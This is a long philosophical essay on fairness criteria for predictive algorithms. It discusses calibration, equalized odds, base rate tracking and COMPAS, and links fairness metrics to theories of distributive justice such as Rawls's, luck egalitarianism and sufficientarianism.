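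The tool is calibrated by race and by age, yet Emily's chance of having the outcome could be 80, 70 or 67.5 percent, depending on which group one uses to judge her. Probability theorists call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one is right. Calibration in every possible group would avoid the problem, but only a perfect predictor could achieve it, since one can always define a group as the people the predictor got wrong. Finding the right class for each person wouldn't help the argument for calibration either, because anyone who knew that class could look up the person's risk directly and wouldn't need calibrated scores.

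Computer scientists have developed a partial remedy, multicalibration, which calibrates a model for a large collection of overlapping groups at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* presents it as a way to keep a model consistent with the evidence from many reference classes. Hu replies that multicalibration makes progress only to the extent that it comes close to solving the reference class problem, because an imperfect model will still be miscalibrated for some groups.

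I think a weaker claim survives.

A judge who knows only a defendant's score and race would have no reason to read the score differently for black and white defendants, which removes one incentive to take race into account. Hu calls such assurances about group averages "cold comfort" to the person with the score.

Fleisher argues that fairness doesn't always require even this much. Suppose a city must decide which houses need lead paint removed. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to have lead paint, but removal is cheap and a missed house could poison a child, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. A 10 then corresponds to a higher chance of lead in Black homeowners' houses, which violates calibration, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. Hedden could answer that giving every house a 10 is a decision to treat them all rather than an estimate, so a criterion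 for predictions doesn't apply.

### Base rate tracking

Eva rejects calibration for a different reason. Suppose an insurer gives some drivers a risk score of 5 percent, but their true risk is 3.75 percent if they are young and 2.5 percent if they are old. The score is miscalibrated to the disadvantage of old drivers. Among drivers with a score of 10 percent, it is miscalibrated in old drivers' favor by an offsetting amount. Eva concludes that the insurer isn't unfair, because it doesn't systematically favor either age group. Hu objects that an old driver with good credit, whom the insurer overcharges relative to a young one, gains nothing from the bargain that old drivers with bad credit get.

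Eva's own criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of another have the outcome, the average scores should differ by 0.3. The idea is that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups needs a matching difference between the groups themselves. The coin predictor passes, since the average score in both rooms is 0.5.

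Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds, for much the same reason. Under equalized odds, the average score in both groups is x for people who lack the outcome and y for people who have it, so the groups' overall averages differ by (y − x) times the difference in base rates. If the base rates are unequal, base rate tracking then requires y − x to be 1, which means perfect prediction. Weakening calibration in other ways can avoid the conflict. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, describe a criterion called Spanning that follows from calibration and is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

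Base rate tracking also implies that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this with the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's discussion of airport screening. Some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, yet everyone's bag is scanned, and many people would see extra searches for high-risk passengers as the unfair policy. The example is a strong objection to a rule for distributing burdens but a weaker one to a rule for estimates, because an airport could estimate that passengers differ in risk and still scan every bag.

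### The case for error rates

Philosophers who emphasize error rates usually care about what a mistake does to the person it affects, which depends on how an institution uses the prediction. In a case from Clinton Castro (2022), which Fleisher retells, a court offers free anger management counseling to defendants whom a prediction tool rates at high risk of violence. Men are more often violent, so the tool wrongly flags a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women. COMPAS had the same kind of gap, but here the gap seems fair because the people wrongly flagged get a counseling voucher.

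Errors can also harm one group more than another. Robert Long (2021) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but holds that a fair institution gives equal weight to the risks and harms of error in each group. If the harms differ, the thresholds for decisions should differ too. A court that regards needlessly detaining someone as exactly as bad as releasing someone who reoffends should detain people whose risk of reoffending is above one half. If detention does twice as much harm to members of a poorer group, who are more likely to lose a job or a home, the threshold for them should be two thirds, because a two-thirds chance of preventing an offense then balances a one-third chance of doing double the harm.

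One might try to detect unequal concern from an algorithm's errors. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged about three black defendants for every two black reoffenders it missed, but only about three white defendants for every four white reoffenders it missed. It looks as if someone worried more about releasing dangerous black defendants than about detaining harmless ones, and had the opposite priority for white defendants. Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) treats a difference in this ratio between groups as a sign of unfairness. Babic and Johnson King (2025) hold that fairness requires decision-makers to care equally about each group, and they too treat unequal ratios as prima facie evidence of unequal concern.

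None of them says that unequal ratios are unfair in themselves, and an example shows why. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and in both, 70 percent of people with long criminal records reoffend, as do 30 percent of those with short records. A court flags everyone with a long record. In group A, 80 people have long records, so the court wrongly flags 24 people who won't reoffend and misses 6 who will. In group B, 20 people have long records, so the court wrongly flags 6 and misses 24. The ratio of wrongly flagged to missed people is four to one in A and one to four in B, although the court applied the same rule and weighed the two errors the same way for everyone.

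The burden on the 24 people in group A may still be unfair. David Gray Grant (2023) points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Someone from a poor neighborhood who would repay a loan, or stay out of trouble, has a harder time proving it than a similar person from a rich neighborhood. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". This unfairness would also explain why calibration doesn't reassure the people it affects, since a score can be calibrated even when the evidence behind it does little to distinguish them from others in their group.

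For Lazar and Stone, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it for that group without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. An institution that uses such a model reinforces the earlier injustice that made the model less accurate for that group. This standard avoids a common objection to equalizing error rates, which is that one can do so simply by making more mistakes about the better-off group. It also gives the intuitive verdict that the coin case is not unfair, for two separate reasons: room B has no history of disadvantage, and no one could improve the predictions.

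### Comparing matched pairs

Fabian Beigang (2023) proposes keeping both predictive parity and equalized odds but applying them only to matched pairs, people from the two groups who are alike in every respect except group membership. In the criminal records example, the 20 people in group B with long records can be matched with 20 of those in group A, and the 20 people in A with short records can be matched with 20 of those in B.

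| | Group A | Group B | Matched people in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 63% | 10% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 63% | 30% |
| Of people flagged, share who reoffend | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Matching equalizes the base rates, so the conflict between the criteria disappears. If a gap in error rates remained among matched people, it would suggest that the tool was responding to group membership itself. But 60 people in each group have no match and drop out of the comparison. Nor can we use the test to decide whether it is fair that so many more people in group A have long records, or whether a record should count against them at all. Fleisher adds that matching relies on idealized assumptions that real cases often don't meet. It also presupposes that race can be separated from the traits that go with it, which some philosophers deny.

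### One formal requirement

*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch 2026) uses "fairness" for procedures and "justice" for their results. Its only formal criterion is equal predictive values across groups, meaning that a positive prediction is right equally often in each group and so is a negative one. It counts a procedure as non-discriminatory if it meets this criterion and serves a legitimate purpose. Distributive justice also requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate to what the procedure achieves and that they fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens in society as a whole.

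Hinsch argues against error rates because they depend on outcomes that are usually unknown when a decision is made. A false positive rate gives the risk of a wrong flag for people who lack the predicted outcome, but a bank uses a score because it doesn't know who those people are. The exception is someone with private knowledge, such as an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. He can take the false positive rate as his own risk of a false alarm. The security staff can't, because they don't know what he knows, and Hinsch denies that they must always act on a passenger's information instead of their own. This exception usually doesn't apply in lending, because applicants can't be certain that they will repay.

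This is a good reason for a decision-maker to consult predictive values first, but it doesn't establish that they must be equal across groups. In the coin case, positive predictions are right 75 percent of the time in room A and 60 percent in room B. Negative predictions are right 87.5 percent of the time in room A and 60 percent in room B. The predictor therefore discriminates against somebody by Hinsch's criterion, even though it gives everyone their exact chances and applies the same threshold to all. Replacing this criterion with calibration would avoid this objection, but it would bring back Hu's question about which groups to use.

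### Condition, evidence or mistake

Hedden and Hinsch both treat a criterion as a condition that a fair predictor has to meet, though they choose different ones. Others make the condition depend on context. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019) argue that equal error rates are necessary when, for example, a school predicts which students will drop out without cash assistance. Fleisher replies that the school might deliberately favor black students to redress past wrongs. Its error rates would then be unequal, and Fleisher considers the policy fair, while acknowledging that this is controversial. (Another of Fleisher's counterexamples, giving the money to every student, doesn't work, because the error rates would then be equal.)

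Fleisher himself holds that a criterion provides defeasible evidence, which further facts can outweigh or cancel. Fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against a suspect even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's knife can be stolen. Similarly, a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness without being necessary or sufficient for it. To use a criterion, an evaluator first works out what results a fair system would produce in the circumstances. If a credit score is meant to help consumers judge whether they can afford a loan, a fair version should be equally informative for black and white users, so a failure of calibration would be a reason to investigate. If repayment rates differ between the groups, a fair score would produce unequal false positive rates, so they are not evidence against it.

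This view accounts for the counterexamples and for the conflicts between criteria, since pieces of evidence can conflict. It is less convincing on COMPAS. Fleisher suggests that the gap in false positive rates may be strong enough evidence of unfairness to override the tool's calibration. But any calibrated, imperfect tool would have such a gap when the base rates differ this much, so the gap is weak evidence about COMPAS in particular and better evidence about whatever made the rearrest rates unequal. Fleisher accepts that the evidence may concern the wider social system, and warns against "news management", altering an algorithm until it satisfies a criterion without removing the cause of the violation.

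The most hostile critique of statistical fairness is Brusseau's (2025) *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness*, which calls on researchers to abandon the approach and delete their work. According to Brusseau, the four errors are confusing fairness with equality, defining it from one party's perspective (the defendant's, say, and not the future victim's), highlighting one side of a disproportion, and starting with social groups instead of individuals. Brusseau prefers Aristotle's definition of fairness as treating equals equally and unequals unequally in proportion to their differences.

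Part of this criticism is sound. Anyone who collects 21 definitions of fairness, as one speaker did in a well-known conference talk, must already have some idea of what makes them definitions of fairness, and few say what it is. But in the argument about disproportion, Brusseau confuses rates with counts, comparing ProPublica's finding to the fact that more men than women fail to get interviews for data engineering jobs because more men apply. Doubling the male applicants would double the number of men rejected without changing the share rejected, and ProPublica compared shares. Aristotle's definition doesn't replace the criteria, because it leaves open which defendants count as equals, which is what ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about.

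### Facts, cases and the word "fair"

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Lazar and Stone's verdict depends on whether a model could be more accurate for a disadvantaged group, and on what others would lose if it were. Long would recommend different thresholds if a night in jail turned out to do more damage to poor defendants than to richer ones.

Other disagreements are about cases, and more data wouldn't settle them. Eva and Hu agree on every number in the insurance example but disagree about whether a bargain for one old driver can make up for overcharging another. People with the same information about airport screening can disagree about whether it would be fair to search some passengers more than others. The coin case is unusual because almost everyone agrees about it, but they dispute whether a verdict about rooms carries over to races. That depends on whether a group's history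 can be part of what makes its treatment unfair.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "fair". Hedden can call an algorithm fair and leave open whether anyone should use it. If it harms a disadvantaged group and no other policy can prevent the harm, there may be good reason to modify or abandon it. Fleisher would call such a system unfair, and Hinsch would call it procedurally fair but unjust, but all three could recommend the same change to a court.

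But they would not always agree about who owes it. Because of their long records, the court flags 24 people in group A who won't reoffend. If those records are long because of past injustice, Hedden's view allows the court to say that its predictions are fair and that the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in how it acts on those predictions or in the society that produced the records. On Grant's view, these people have a complaint about the predictions themselves. Deciding between these views requires an account of how a society should share the burden of its unavoidable mistakes, and none of the criteria contains one.

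## Which theories of distributive justice lie behind fairness metrics?

An institution that makes imperfect predictions has to decide who will bear its mistakes. Philosophers of distributive justice, which concerns how a society should share benefits and burdens, have argued about such decisions for decades. *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (Binns, 2018) surveys their theories for machine learning researchers. Some computer scientists had already drawn on philosophers such as John Rawls, but Binns found their use of philosophy limited and somewhat ad hoc. Binns concludes that "fairness" in machine learning is a placeholder for several egalitarian ideas. Philosophers distinguish these ideas because they can recommend opposite policies.

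A principle of distributive justice has two parts, which *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the measure and the rule. The measure is what people get more or less of, and the rule is how they should share it. A fairness metric combines the two. For "equal false positive rates", the measure is the chance of being wrongly flagged and the rule is equality. One could accept that measure but reject that rule.

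### Three policies for two groups

Suppose a city has three ways to distribute a benefit between two groups of equal size. The table gives the average benefit per person in each group. For now, assume that everyone in a group gets that group's average.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Both groups together | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 14 | 5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Z | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 3 |

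Utilitarians want the largest total, so they will choose X. Strict egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people have less than others, so they will prefer Y.

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) offers a reason to choose Z. Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class or talents. He argues that they would adopt the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if these benefit the worst off. The general rule, maximin, is to make the worst-off position as good as possible. It favors Z because the worse-off group gets 7 instead of 6 or 5.

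Derek Parfit described a less absolute view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. How much it matters depends on the recipient's own level, not on whether other people have more. Suppose a unit for the worse-off group is worth k units for the better-off group. X then has a value of 14 + 5k and Z a value of 10 + 7k, so Z is better than X if k is greater than 2. Y is never the best option, because Z gives both groups more.

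Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters is whether each person has enough. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) uses his example of ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units exist. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but eight could survive if they got five each. If 6 is enough in the city's case, this view rules out X but gives no reason to prefer Z to Y.

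### Levelling down

In the move from Z to Y, everyone in group A loses 4 units and everyone in group B loses 1, which makes the result more equal. According to the levelling-down objection, a change that is worse for everyone can't be an improvement in any respect, so equality has no value in itself.

Some egalitarians accept the implication. G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin hold that justice is a form of equality even if the only way to achieve it is to level down, but they treat justice as one value among several, so the city could call Y more just and still choose Z. Parfit also distinguished people who object to inequality itself from people who object to how it came about. If group B has less because group A cheated it, the second kind of egalitarian has a complaint against Z, but making both groups poorer would not answer that complaint.

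The objection applies to most fairness metrics. According to Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, standard practice is still to calculate one number, such as the gap in selection rates, and compare it with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule. If the city applied that rule to these benefits, Z would fail, because 7 is 70 percent of 10. Y would pass, although group B gets less under it.

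*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann et al., 2023) gives a medical example. A new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients serious side effects. On a scale of healthy life lost over one year, a patient loses nothing if cured without side effects, 0.4 if untreated, and 0.8 if cured with side effects. Treatment is therefore worth the risk only for patients whose chance of side effects is below 50%, and the hospital treats exactly those patients. Minority patients are more likely to suffer side effects because the drug trials did not represent them well, so the hospital treats fewer of them.

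Statistical parity would require the hospital to treat more minority patients, fewer majority patients, or both. A minority patient with a 30 percent chance of avoiding side effects would face an expected loss of 0.56 instead of 0.4. A majority patient with a 70 percent chance who was turned away would lose 0.4 instead of an expected 0.24. Both groups would be worse off on average.

The example depends on the hospital's threshold matching the patients' own break-even point. If the hospital had saved money by treating only people with a 70 percent chance or better, parity could have helped minority patients with chances between 50 and 70 percent. So statistical parity doesn't always level down, but you can't tell from the metric when it does, because it counts treatments, not their effects on people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports cases in which constraints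 meant to increase fairness left certain subgroups significantly worse off.

### Equal shares of what?

So far the numbers have stood for an unnamed "benefit". Rawls would count primary goods, which include income, wealth, rights, liberties and opportunities. Amartya Sen objected in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need much more money than others to get around the same city. Sen proposed comparing capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. If members of group B could do only half as much with each unit, policy Y would leave the groups with unequal capabilities.

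*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* argues that Sen's objection applies even more strongly to fairness metrics, because they typically cover at most a small part of what Rawls would count. A metric that compares approval rates treats an approval as worth the same to everybody. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan question this assumption in *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. If rich people see targeted advertisements for useful products and poor people see ones for payday loans, only the rich benefit, even if both groups see equally many advertisements.

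A capability metric would compare what people could do after the decision. This is hard to measure in practice, since a bank knows how many loans it made but not what each borrower was able to do with the money. Elizabeth Anderson, whom Binns also discusses, would ask whether citizens have equal political and democratic status rather than how much of anything they have.

### Which differences should people answer for?

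Few egalitarians want everyone to end up with the same amount regardless of their choices. Luck egalitarians such as Cohen and Richard Arneson accept inequalities that result from free choices but not those that result from brute luck. Binns points out that this distinction gives defendants an objection to COMPAS that doesn't depend on race. Some of the program's items concern a defendant's family or neighborhood, including circumstances the defendant didn't choose, such as having a parent who went to jail.

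Anderson objects that luck egalitarianism would not compensate people who give up paid work to care for a dependent, because they chose to do so. Binns adds the case of someone who chooses to stay in a high-crime neighborhood to improve it. A luck egalitarian risk tool could count their address against them.

Theories of desert hold that what people should get depends on what they have done. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish desert from merit, which they define as how well a person would serve the institution's goals. An employer who wants uninterrupted service may see less merit in an applicant who plans to have children. But if she has prepared for the job as well as the other applicants, she deserves the same chance. A metric based on desert would compare hiring rates for men and women with equal preparation, while one based on this employer's idea of merit would compare the rates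 for men and women with the same expected length of service.

Rawls also calls for fair equality of opportunity in the competition for jobs and offices. This means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever social class they were born into. A luck egalitarian can object that nobody chooses their talents either. Rawls agrees that talents are undeserved, and his difference principle limits how much people can gain from them.

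Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, turn these ideas into a formula. They divide everything about a person into circumstances, c, for which the person isn't accountable, and factors for which the person is. The accountable factors determine d, the benefit the person should get. If a is the benefit the person actually gets, the difference is the person's undeserved advantage or disadvantage:

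u = a − d

The Rawlsian condition is that, among people with the same d, u has the same distribution whatever their circumstances:

F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d) for all c, c′ and d

To get equalized odds from this, suppose a bank owes a loan to everyone who would repay and to nobody else. Then d is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for people who would default, and a is 1 if the bank lends and 0 if it refuses. Among people who would repay, u is 0 with a loan and −1 without one, so the condition requires the bank to refuse the same share of them in each group. Among people who would default, u is 1 with a loan and 0 without one, so the bank must wrongly approve the same share of them in each group. These two requirements together make up equalized odds.

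Other choices of a and d produce other metrics.

| Metric | What a person should get (d) | What a person gets (a) | Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The actual outcome | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The squared error | Rawlsian |
| Equal predictive values | The prediction | The actual outcome | Luck egalitarian |

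The table shows what one has to believe to use each metric as a standard of equal opportunity. Statistical parity assumes that everybody has the same claim. Equal accuracy treats errors that help a person the same as errors that harm them, such as overpaying and underpaying an employee. Equalized odds assumes that people with the same outcome are equally deserving. But Heidari and colleagues warn that outcomes may reflect past injustice, and the Rawlsian formula requires that d not depend on circumstances. Family wealth often affects whether someone repays a loan, so equalized odds in lending is Rawlsian only if one assumes that repayment doesn't depend on circumstances, which Rawls would have reason to doubt.

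The luck egalitarian row uses an idea from the economist John Roemer, who compares people by their rank within their own group. Suppose years of education measure effort. Among the women, Alice has five years and Anna has three. Among the men, Ben has seven and Bob has five. The Rawlsian condition gives Alice and Bob the same prospects, while Roemer's rule gives Alice the same prospects as Ben because each ranks first in their group. Under Roemer's rule, Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice.

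Heidari and colleagues derive equal predictive values from Roemer's rule by assuming that people are accountable for their predicted risk and not for what later happens. The law treats drunk drivers this way when it punishes them alike for the danger they create, whether or not they crash. But the derivation also assumes that people with the same prediction have the same rank within their group. If a model predicts that 50 of 100 students in one group will pass an exam and 20 of 100 in another, the student ranked 40th is predicted to pass in the first group and fail in the second. The metric therefore departs from Roemer's rule whenever the groups have different shares of positive predictions.

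Heidari and colleagues leave it to others to decide which factors count as circumstances and which people are accountable for. Roemer proposed that societies decide this democratically. Heidari and colleagues also reinterpret the impossibility theorems as conflicts between moral assumptions, because equalized odds and equal predictive values rest on different views of what people are accountable for. An institution can therefore choose between the metrics by deciding which view it accepts, but someone who finds both views plausible still can't satisfy both metrics.

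### How far back should an institution look?

Roemer says that disagreements about equal opportunity come down to "when the competition starts". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe three answers.

On the narrow view of equal opportunity, a decision-maker should treat people alike if they are similarly qualified now. On the broad view, associated with Rawls, society should be organized so that people of equal ability and ambition can do equally well over their lives. This is mostly the job of institutions such as schools, and taxpayers bear the cost. The middle view, like the narrow one, concerns the decision itself, but it requires the decision-maker to discount differences that stem from past injustice or misfortune. Texas does something like this by guaranteeing places at its public universities to students in the top 10 percent of their high school class, so that students at poorly funded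 schools compete with their own classmates. Under the middle view, the institution making the decision bears the cost, though it may pass it on.

Because of their long criminal records, the court in the earlier example flagged 24 people in group A who would not reoffend. On the narrow view, the court did nothing wrong if records are relevant to risk. On the broad view, the government should have prevented whatever unjust conditions made the records so long. Only the middle view requires the court itself to give the records less weight. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan acknowledge that the middle view has no obvious limit. Taken to its conclusion, it could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who can't repay it, because that person could have repaid it in a just world.

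They connect calibration with the narrow view, since a lender that uses only relevant facts and interprets them the same way for everyone will tend to satisfy it. Treating similar people similarly also belongs to the narrow view, unless the institution adjusts its idea of similarity for past disadvantage, for example by counting a 1200 on the SAT from a deprived school as a 1400. Statistical parity resembles the broad view because it equalizes results, but they call the relationship tenuous, since equal results in one decision need not lead to equal lives. A bank could also discourage half of a group from applying and still satisfy statistical parity, calibration and equalized odds as well as before.

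### Different rules for different goods

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argues that each social good has its own principle of distribution, which depends on what the good means to the community. Medical care might go to people who need it and jobs to people who are qualified. Injustice arises when people's success with one good gets them another, as when rich people get better medical care because they are rich. Under what Walzer calls complex equality, a citizen's standing in one sphere can't be "undercut by his standing in some other sphere".

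Binns uses this idea to explain why a test for a job seems fair and a test for voting doesn't. Voting rights shouldn't depend on talent or effort, so an equal chance to pass the test isn't enough. Fairness metrics might differ between spheres for the same reason. Equality of opportunity could be appropriate for job interviews, while an airport might aim for equal search rates across groups, even if their base rates differ, for the sake of social solidarity.

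In *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, Wielinga applies Walzer's theory to an algorithm that selects recipients of unemployment benefits for fraud inspections. If these benefits should go to people who need them, wrongly withholding them is a very serious harm. Wielinga therefore favors equal false positive rates for people with and without a university education, but also wants the rate to be low for everybody. A metric that only compares groups would be satisfied even if the agency wrongly flagged half of the honest recipients in each group.

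Complex equality is better suited to class than to race or gender, as Wielinga concedes. Money and education are social goods that can improperly affect how other goods are distributed, but race isn't a good that anyone distributes. Walzer's theory can still condemn an agency that withholds benefits because of race, since benefits should be distributed according to need, but it doesn't treat racial injustice as a distinct kind of injustice.

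### Four choices behind a metric

Baumann and co-authors combine these disagreements into a framework. Anyone who uses a group metric has to answer four questions:

- What counts as a benefit or a harm to the people affected, and how large is it?
- Which groups should be compared?
- What, if anything, gives some people a stronger claim than others?
- Which pattern should the benefits follow: equality, maximin, priority or sufficiency?

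Let U be the benefit, G the group and J the feature that differentiates claims. The egalitarian pattern then requires the average benefit to be equal among people with equal claims:

E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B)

If every favorable decision is worth 1, every unfavorable one is worth 0 and nobody has a special claim, the formula is equivalent to statistical parity. If only people who would repay have a claim, it requires lenders to approve the same share of them in each group. A bank that applies this standard to men and women assumes that a loan is worth the same to each of them and that it can ignore what happens to people who default. It also commits to equality even if that makes both groups worse off. Baumann and co-authors think people could reasonably dispute each of these assumptions.

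The framework improves on the mapping by Heidari and colleagues because it doesn't build in equality, and because the benefit can depend on both the decision and the outcome, as it did for the cancer patients. It is less convincing for predictive parity, which fits the formula only if one treats the decision as the basis of a person's claim and the outcome as the benefit. For COMPAS, the benefit to flagged defendants would then depend on whether they were arrested again, and the comparison would leave out their detention. Northpointe defended predictive parity as a rule for interpreting a flag, which seems a better account of the metric than any theory about sharing benefits.

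Some theories don't fit the framework. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged their property justly, whatever pattern results. Heidari and colleagues describe a related libertarian view on which a company may use any algorithm it likes, including one that considers race, as long as it violates nobody's rights. On this view, comparing rates could not show that such a company had acted unjustly.

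### Can a single decision be Rawlsian?

Computer scientists cite Rawls more readily than any other philosopher, and several have proposed "Rawlsian" algorithms that do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects that Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, such as its constitution, and not for the outputs of a model. Rawls's difference principle also defines the worst off by income and wealth, so researchers who apply it to groups defined by gender or race have changed it. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) criticizes much of the field more broadly for "a naïve understanding of philosophical theories".

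The objection is worth taking seriously in practice, because a bank that helps the worst-off group among its applicants may not be helping the worst-off people in society, who may never apply for a loan. A single lender also can't tell whether taxes, schools or other lenders already compensate for its decisions. Iason Gabriel (2022) argues that AI should count as part of the basic structure. This claim is more plausible for a system that courts or employers use throughout a country than for one company's model.

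Maximin also leaves out part of Rawls's theory. He gives fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, so he wouldn't choose Z merely because group B gets more under it than under the other options. If B gets 7 and A gets 10 because members of B have worse prospects than equally talented and ambitious members of A, B's extra income doesn't justify the inequality. An algorithm that maximizes the worst-off group's average doesn't check whether opportunities are fair.

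Silva goes further, arguing that Rawls's theory is ill-equipped to deal with racist and sexist AI decisions because it abstracts from the power that some social groups have over others. The theory might even permit leaving a particular bias alone if removing it would delay progress toward a just society. Silva prefers Iris Marion Young's account of injustice, which makes such power central. The criticism is strong against the difference principle but weaker against fair equality of opportunity. Amazon's recruiting tool, one of Silva's examples, learned from the résumés of past hires to favor men. A Rawlsian could object that if employers in general used such a tool, women would have worse prospects than equally able and willing men. But that is an objection to a pattern in the labor market, and it would not show which rejected applicant the tool had wronged.

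### Persons and group averages

Most theories of distributive justice concern what each person should have, while the metrics compare averages across groups. Suppose that under policy Z half the members of group B get 14 and the other half get nothing. B's average is still 7, so Z still looks best for the worst-off group. But the worst-off people now get 0 under Z and 6 under Y, so maximin favors Y when applied to persons. If 6 is enough, Z leaves a quarter of the population without enough and Y leaves nobody without enough. The levelling-down objection to Y no longer applies, because moving from Z to Y now helps someone.

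Hertweck and colleagues conclude that replacing "person" with "group" in a theory of justice can produce a metric that contradicts the theory. They instead propose "approximate justice", in which the theory describes an ideal distribution among individuals. No real system achieves that ideal, so a fairness metric tests whether deviations from it fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

Suppose every student in a class deserves a B, but a teacher gives a C to each member of one small group. The grades are nearly equal overall, so the class comes close to the egalitarian ideal, and only a comparison of the groups reveals the teacher's bias. Conversely, if a bank clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin, approval rates will be about equal across groups, but people who would repay will get loans only by chance.

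The right way to compare groups depends on the ideal of justice. If everyone should have enough, Hertweck and colleagues would compare the share of each group that reaches the minimum, since the size of a shortfall doesn't matter when, for example, half a pill cures nobody. If the worst off should do as well as possible, an ideal called maximin, they suggest checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5 percent. Suppose six workers, three from each of two equally talented groups, earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. Under maximin, it makes no difference who earns which wage, since the lowest is 10 either way. But it seems worse if the three lowest earners all belong to the same group.

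An institution could still do better on these comparisons by levelling down, pushing some people below the minimum so that each group has the same share of people with enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues (2023) therefore propose "leveling up", which requires every group to reach a minimum rate of, say, correct approvals. Whether that is sufficient depends on whether it is unjust for 100 percent of one group but only 90 percent of another to have enough, a question Hertweck and colleagues leave open.

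Approximate justice gives a good rationale for equalized odds. If a bank's ideal is to lend to everyone who would repay and to nobody else, each refusal of someone who would repay deviates from that ideal, and error rates show which group's members face such refusals more often. But the metric then depends on an ideal that the bank has to defend separately. If loans should instead go to the people who need them most, some of those refusals are not deviations, and the bank can't identify the people it has wronged from its repayment records.

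## If the data describe an unjust world accurately, what should a model aim at?

A bank's repayment records can contain errors, but they can also accurately describe people whose finances an injustice has damaged. Better record-keeping would remove the errors, but it would also record the damage more exactly.

### Statistical bias and societal bias

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish statistical bias from societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is. Societal bias is present when the data record objectionable social structures, even if the data are representative and accurate.

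Statistical bias can come from how people are selected for the data. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. It could assume that they would have behaved like similar borrowers, or that it was right to refuse them, but Mitchell and colleagues distrust both assumptions. Statistical bias can also come from measurement. Immigrant communities have historically done more of their lending informally, so records from formal banks alone leave out many of the loans that people in these communities repaid.

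Mitchell and colleagues say that if a court could measure crime perfectly, the data would have no statistical bias but would still be biased in the moral sense, because crime rates also reflect an unjust society, including how it defines crime.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* proposes that the people who build a predictive model remove statistical bias, and that the people who set the rule for decisions based on its predictions correct societal bias. If men and women looking for work should have equal chances of finding it but don't, the model should show the difference accurately so that an employment agency can respond to it.

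Societies sometimes let moral judgments shape the data. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. An older bankruptcy might still help a lender predict default, but the rule stops it from counting against someone forever. Mitchell and colleagues describe such rules as normative decisions about how to evaluate a person, which have little to do with accuracy.

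### Similar people, similar outcomes

One answer to the question of what a model should aim at is that it should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this principle, known as individual fairness, into a mathematical condition. Someone first has to specify a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 if they are alike for the purposes of the decision to 1 if they are completely different. A classifier M then gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it is fair if, for every pair of people,

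D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are at a distance of 0.1 and one has an 80 percent chance of getting a loan, the other must have a chance between 70 and 90 percent.

The definition uses probabilities because a strict cutoff treats some very similar people very differently. With a cutoff of 70, someone who scores 69 is rejected and someone who scores 70 is accepted. A lottery whose odds rise gradually with the score avoids this. Giving everyone the same odds would also satisfy the condition, so Dwork and colleagues let the institution choose the classifier that best serves its own goals from those that satisfy it.

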